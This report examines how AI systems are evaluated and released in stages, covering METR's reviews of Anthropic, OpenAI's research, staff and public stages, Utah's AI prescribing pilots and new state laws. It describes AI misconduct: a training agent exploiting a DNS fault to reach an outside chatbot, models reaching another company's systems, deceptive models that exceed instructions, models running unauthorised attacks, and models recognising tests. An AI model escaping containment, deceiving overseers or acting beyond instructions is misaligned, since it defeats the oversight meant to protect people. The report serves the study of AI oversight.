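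Outside evaluators now have far more access to AI companies' systems than they used to. In a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) adds that the companies supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company's stated aim, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. But more access doesn't always mean more testing. During the 11-week assessment, METR worked from records and interviews, and it neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

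Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR, and that the two organisations are too close. An accountant with close ties to a client might have to refuse to audit it, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

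METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and imprecise questions. In November it said that the August report understated the acceleration. These criticisms are some evidence of independent judgement, but unless the law requires a developer to admit auditors, the developer decides how much they see and how much they may publish.

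### Can anyone explain why a model is safe?

Anthropic argued in its August report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they judged the company's reasoning without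 running new tests on its models.

The best evidence that understanding is falling behind capability is that safety arguments are becoming harder to check. "The model isn't able to cause a catastrophe" is a good safety argument, and evaluators can check it as long as they have relevant tasks that the model fails. But it gets weaker with every gain in capability. The argument that could replace it, "the model is able to but won't", depends on measuring propensities, which is harder because a model may recognise a test. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations in its *Risk Report* (2026), along with the possibilities that models have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes and that their tendencies change suddenly with scale.

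Studying a model's internal activity might eventually support the second argument. Zhang and colleagues used this activity to predict emergent misalignment before it occurred, but they were looking for a known fault that they had caused on purpose. A developer who wants to rule out misalignment would have to look for faults that nobody has described, in a model that may contain none.

### The call for a science of evaluation

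Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* (January 2024) argued that people were starting to base important decisions on evaluations before the field had the standards and statistical methods to support them. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) made a similar case. It drew on the testing of aircraft, vehicles and medicines, and concluded that measurements should reflect performance in real use, that researchers should keep refining them, and that the field needs institutions and shared norms.

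Researchers have since made progress on all of these. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates rates of misconduct from real conversations. OpenAI has stopped reporting a benchmark it found faulty, and METR has replaced its task set twice in 2026. NIST has published statistical methods for evaluators, and several developers now let outsiders examine internal models. Researchers still have no way to say in advance how much a good result proves about the next model.

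### Is the gap really widening?

There is a reasonable case that understanding isn't falling behind. Automated testing lets a developer examine far more replies than people could read. Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time, which makes tests easier to repeat. Prediction has improved too, for example through ADeLe's forecasts of how a model will do on individual questions. And AI that speeds up building models should also speed up studying them.

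How much it will help depends on who has the best AI. Cotra estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Because extra computing power also contributes to that progress, software improvements would have to come about two to three times as fast. Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't change, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so

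increase in labour = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times.

Cotra's final guess is about a tenfold gain, since new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report from internal models. Outside evaluators mostly have to work with released models, which are weaker, so they probably gain less. METR's November results suggest that AI is worse at designing tests than at running them. Cheaper computing also doesn't reduce the cost of timing people on long tasks.

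Developers are getting better at measuring common faults that a grader can recognise in a single reply, but they are falling behind in finding the upper limits of what the strongest models can do and in showing that a model has no hidden tendency to cause harm. The evidence that they are falling behind comes mostly from 2026 and from one company, so it shows that a gap exists more clearly than it shows how fast the gap is growing.

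Developers could make the trend measurable by committing to forecasts before every release and publishing the errors. If the median error in OpenAI's simulations stays at a factor of 1.5 over the next ten releases while the models keep improving, understanding of those behaviours is keeping pace with capability, but if the error rises to a factor of 3, understanding is falling behind.

### The evidence dilemma

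Governments and companies can't always wait for such records. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments and companies act early, on weak evidence, their rules may turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm they want to prevent may happen first.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a type of AI system is dangerous, in which case it will do $100 billion of damage. A rule costing $3 billion would cut that damage in half. Adopting the rule now saves an expected $5 billion, for a net gain of $2 billion. Alternatively, a government could spend a year finding out whether the danger is real and adopt the rule only if it is. The expected cost of the rule falls to $0.3 billion, but the rule comes too late if the damage happens within the year. If f is the chance of that,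 given that the danger is real, the expected net gain from waiting, in billions of dollars, is

5 × (1 − f) − 0.3.

Waiting is better if f is below 54%. The case for waiting is weaker if progress is faster, because more can go wrong in the same year. It is also weaker if a year of research won't settle the question, and the METR reviewers' doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that it might not. It is stronger if the rule costs more or works less well than expected.

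One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns progress that is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Even after 11 weeks of privileged access, METR's 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2, so it did not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold. But the policy also counts progress the company expects, and on 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. Counting expected progress lets a company act before the measurements are conclusive, although it also makes the decision depend on the company's own forecast.

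## How does staged deployment work, and what should a system show before each stage?

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, to more people or for more uses each time, with a check before each step. It lets a developer act on weak evidence at limited risk, because a mistake in an early stage affects few people and the results inform the next decision. It works only if failures tend to appear early and someone is prepared to stop the release.

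### Rules to set before the first stage

The firm with the new coding assistant could first give it to 20 programmers, for work on internal tools only. Before they start, the firm should write down what it expects to happen, how it will watch for problems, who will decide whether to widen the trial or withdraw the assistant, and which results would justify each decision.

Suppose the firm forecasts that the assistant will damage files in 15 of every 100,000 jobs, and the first stage covers 20,000 jobs. The firm should expect three incidents. If the forecast is right, the chance of eight or more is only about 1%, so the firm could reasonably withdraw the assistant at eight. But if the true rate is double the forecast, the chance of reaching eight is still only about one in four. With 200,000 jobs, the firm could set the limit at 44 incidents and would detect a doubled rate almost every time.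 A small first stage limits the damage, but it also makes the firm less likely to discover that its forecast was too low.

The rules should also cover what happens after a failed stage. If the firm makes a small change and starts counting again, a bad system can pass by luck. A system that fails in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure. Over ten attempts, it has an almost 40% chance of at least one clean run. The firm could guard against this by requiring a longer clean run after each failed one.

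The firm also has to be able to withdraw the assistant in practice. If the programmers have switched off their old tools by the end of the first stage, the firm may keep a faulty assistant because going back would be too disruptive.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. It announced the model in February but published only a version with 124 million parameters, because it was worried about uses such as fake news and spam. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners studied during those months, including how credible people found the text and how well software could detect it.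 When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI could not undo a stage once it had published a model's weights, because thousands of people had downloaded them. If the 774-million-parameter version had turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could have held back the larger one but could not have withdrawn the one already released. It was also hard to hold others to the delay. Two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, before OpenAI had finished its staged release.

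*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through the developer's website, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More openness lets more outsiders study a system and spreads power more widely, but gives the developer less control over misuse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs to resolve its main doubts about the model first, for example through a period of hosted access.

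Anthropic staged its release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 by type of user. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that the company found the model could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems. Anthropic gave several organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own systems, rather than releasing the model generally.

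This gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have an equally good tool. The head start lasts only until somebody else builds such a model, and about five months later OpenAI announced that its own model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Restricted access also concentrates power, because Anthropic decides who gets in, and a small software company outside the programme has to wait for others to find the flaws in its products. The programme is also a poor test of general release, because security teams use a model very differently from the public. Their experience can show how good the model is at finding flaws, but it gives little indication of how often strangers will try to abuse it.

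### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and public release

A model can cause harm before any outsider has access to it, as when models that OpenAI was testing reached another company's systems in July 2026. A deployment plan that begins with the first customers starts too late for such models. After several failures, OpenAI adopted its current approach, which treats research and staff use as separate stages with a review between them.

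OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial that worked as intended, in which a limited number of staff used a model trained for long tasks. The trial revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how such a model would behave. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

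Another pause followed in September. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, an agent doing a training task on 20 September found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

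The monitor worked quickly, and people took most of the time. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this helps little if staff take two hours to decide whether to give one. A more important change, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), is that the system now pauses the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

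OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the three stages. The details in this table come from 日本時事新聞 and EconoTimes:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Containment and monitoring | Tests of how the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect misconduct, partly by replaying staff coding sessions |
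| Staff use | The internet, OpenAI's source code, its internal messages and systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring | More safety tests, simulated attacks, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
| Public release | Customers' data and tools, in far more varied settings | Alignment, filters and investigation of suspicious accounts | None, as this is the last stage |

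The second stage involves few people, but the model can do a great deal. A faulty model with access to OpenAI's source code could damage the systems meant to monitor its successor. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how cautious a stage is. What the model can change and whether anyone can undo it matter at least as much.

The review has blocked at least one release. In September OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception and more likely to exceed its instructions than earlier models. The decision came just before the company's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, so it probably hurt the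 company.

One blocked release doesn't show how many faulty models are released. On the day the news broke, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already public. Jackson reports that in simulations it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The model often seemed to detect the simulation, so the rate of such attacks in real use is uncertain, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

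### The first hundred patients in Utah

A pilot in Utah has much simpler stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI system prescribe treatments for mild to moderate acne, based on photographs of patients' faces and their answers to health questions. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each recommendation before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, physicians review prescriptions after the system has issued them. Oversight then becomes lighter. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) instead reports that the second stage ends at the 500th patient, with weekly samples after that.

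By the rule of three, no failures among the first 100 patients would mean the true failure rate is probably below 3%. No failures among the first 500 would lower the limit to 0.6%. These limits are good enough for a mild failure, such as a cream that doesn't work. The system prescribes only treatments that go on the skin, and anything else goes to a clinician, so the design rules out many of the worst errors without relying on the failure count.

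A trial this small can easily miss rare harms. If one patient in 5,000 has a severe reaction that a doctor would have foreseen, a trial of 500 patients has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. The average can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. If 25 of the 500 patients have very dark skin and the system makes no mistakes with them, its failure rate for that group could still be as high as 11%. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, hopes to extend the service to patients from the age of 13. Results from adults would be weak evidence about teenagers, so the first teenage patients should count as a new first stage.

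The count also applies to only one version of the system. If Nolla replaced the model after the 300th patient, only the next 200 would be direct evidence about the new one, and the limit would rise from 0.6% to 1.5%. The company could instead run the new model on the records of the first 300 patients and check each changed recommendation. That would cost much less than starting again, though it wouldn't show how patients respond to the new prescriptions.

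Fadul points to more than 10,000 cases that the company tested beforehand. If those cases resembled live ones and contained no serious failure, the upper limit on the serious failure rate would be about 0.03%. But real patients may take worse photographs or leave out part of their history, and in the Oxford trial of chatbots much of the failure came from what people left out. The live stage is meant to check whether the test cases resembled real ones, and the weekly follow-ups can reveal poor results that a doctor reading the file would miss.

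An earlier pilot in Utah shows why the definition of failure matters. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Human Progress reports that, in the first results, the AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations.

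"At least one of two" is a generous standard. If the two physicians' judgements were independent, 97% would mean that each agreed with the AI only about 83% of the time, because

1 − (1 − 0.83)² ≈ 0.97.

Doctors tend to disagree about the same difficult cases, so the true figure for a single physician is probably higher. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data and that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

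Doctronic's AI sent the other 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of those referrals too cautious. About 9% of all patients therefore saw a doctor unnecessarily. A rule that counts only bad prescriptions would reward a system for referring everyone, so the rule should also limit unnecessary referrals.

Slower stages also delay access to care. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. Delaying an acne service by three months does little harm, but delaying renewals of blood-pressure drugs could do more. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, however, Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" and warns that renewing stable prescriptions is a less modest step than it seems.

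Utah can at least end the experiment easily. Its agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement. Nolla sends the office monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. The expiry date is a useful safeguard because, unlike a permanent licence, the agreement ends unless someone makes a case for continuing it.

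### What evidence could open a stage?

Counting successful cases provides enough evidence for an acne cream, but not for a model that could help with a cyberattack, because a single failure may be unacceptable. Developers and their critics have proposed several other kinds of evidence.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risks before OpenAI will deploy it, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already extended its monitoring of Astra on 7 August, when it thought the model might be that capable.

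Capability thresholds assume that a model unable to carry out an attack needs no safeguard against doing so. But inability is hard to show, because a test may not bring out everything a model can do. Thresholds also cover only the listed dangers, and they measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its tendencies. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold can't show whether the safeguards are sufficient.

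Safety cases are meant to set out what a system should show before each stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes them as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, of the kind used in other industries where failures can kill people. It argues that developers should have to produce one before continuing any large reinforcement learning run.

For the coding assistant, the main claim might be that it won't delete customer data. The firm would divide this into smaller claims: that the assistant has no permission to delete the data, that a monitor stops attempts to gain permission, and that backups can restore anything lost. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can see which part to dispute.

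Such arguments are weakest where they combine the parts. If each of the three protections fails once in 100 attempts and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. But if one stolen administrator password would defeat all three, and the assistant can obtain it once in 1,000 attempts, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher. OpenAI's July incident involved a shared weakness of this kind, because the models used one internal service both to pass messages between supposedly separate agents and to reach the internet. A safety case can also omit a danger that nobody thought of. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says new levels of capability make it hard to bring them up to the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

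A developer can also test its understanding of a system by forecasting, before each stage, how the system will behave and scoring the forecasts afterwards. This usually gives a clearer signal than the other kinds of evidence. If the developer predicts the rates of 20 faults, releases the system to 1% of customers and is right about 18 of them, it has shown some understanding of the system. If it is wrong about ten, it has reason to pause even if the errors were harmless, because it evidently doesn't know how the system behaves.

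A developer can choose easy things to predict, so an outside body should choose some of the questions. The forecasts should also be more accurate than simply assuming that nothing has changed since the last model. OpenAI's simulated forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not more accurate than that assumption overall, so this test would be hard to pass at present. Even a good record applies mainly to the same kinds of users and faults, so accurate forecasts for programmers are little help in predicting what criminals will attempt.

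Outside review is meant to correct for the developer's interest in a favourable answer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its systems from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics say the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work,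 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Access to employees matters because an assessor who sees only the documents a company selects can check its reasoning but may not learn what it left out. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that checking the reasoning is worthwhile on its own. An assessor who finds a serious fault can't stop the release unless somebody has agreed to act on the finding.

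What a system should show therefore depends on what the next stage allows. Before the coding assistant works on any real code, the firm should test that the assistant's permissions hold, ideally by having another AI system try to get around them. Before the firm expands access from 20 programmers to all of them, the forecasts for common faults should have held up. Before the assistant can change the live payment system, where one mistake could be very expensive, the firm would need more than a clean record. It would also need a working way to undo the damage, and an outsider should have tried to find a failure that defeats several protections at once.

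### Duties to disclose and powers to stop

Most of the new laws require developers to say what they are doing. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the payments news service The Paypers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the three main state laws:

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
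| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

None of these laws requires the state's approval before a release. A published framework does let outsiders hold the company to its commitments, and the company can be fined for ignoring them. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, but its law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom that is a small amount. Illinois goes further by requiring an audit in which someone other than the developer checks its claims, but a yearly audit may come months after a model's release.

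Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess serious risks and report to EU officials on their most capable models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* explains that OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether these reports need updating. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. These reviews account for model updates better than a single check at launch would. The Act also lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

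Rules that apply at release can miss the earlier stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers models released to outsiders but only some cases of internal use. California has therefore used older laws to respond to the July incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and asks for a court order. A court can compel a company to change how it tests models, but only after a lawsuit, which usually comes after the harm has occurred.

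*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes the executive order of June 2026 as a voluntary framework under which the federal government tests advanced models. Five developers had already agreed to such tests. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

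The US government has shown that it can stop a release, but developers don't know in advance what evidence would satisfy it. This power would work better if the government published its conditions, because developers could then prepare the evidence and outsiders could tell whether officials treat companies equally. Jackson argues that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. That would take the decision away from companies with a financial interest in it, but officials would have to rely on the same uncertain tests and might hold back useful systems out of caution.

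Shared conditions would also help with competitive pressure. A company that delays a release alone may lose customers without making anyone safer if a less careful competitor launches a similar model. OpenAI allowed for this in 2025, when it said it might change its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*). The exception is understandable, but if every developer adopts it, the least careful one sets the standard for all. OpenAI now favours collective limits. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers, stronger public institutions to test models before deployment, and government action to change companies' incentives.

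*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a more specific plan from December. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models reached an agreed threshold. One measure of whether a model had reached it would be perplexity, which is calculated from the model's loss on text. Developers predict loss better than any other quantity, so they could estimate before a training run whether the model would reach the threshold, and prepare the safeguards in time. But loss is an incomplete guide to a model's abilities, especially after reinforcement learning. Perplexity could give early warning that a review is due, but the review would have to rely on tests of what the model can do and tends to do.
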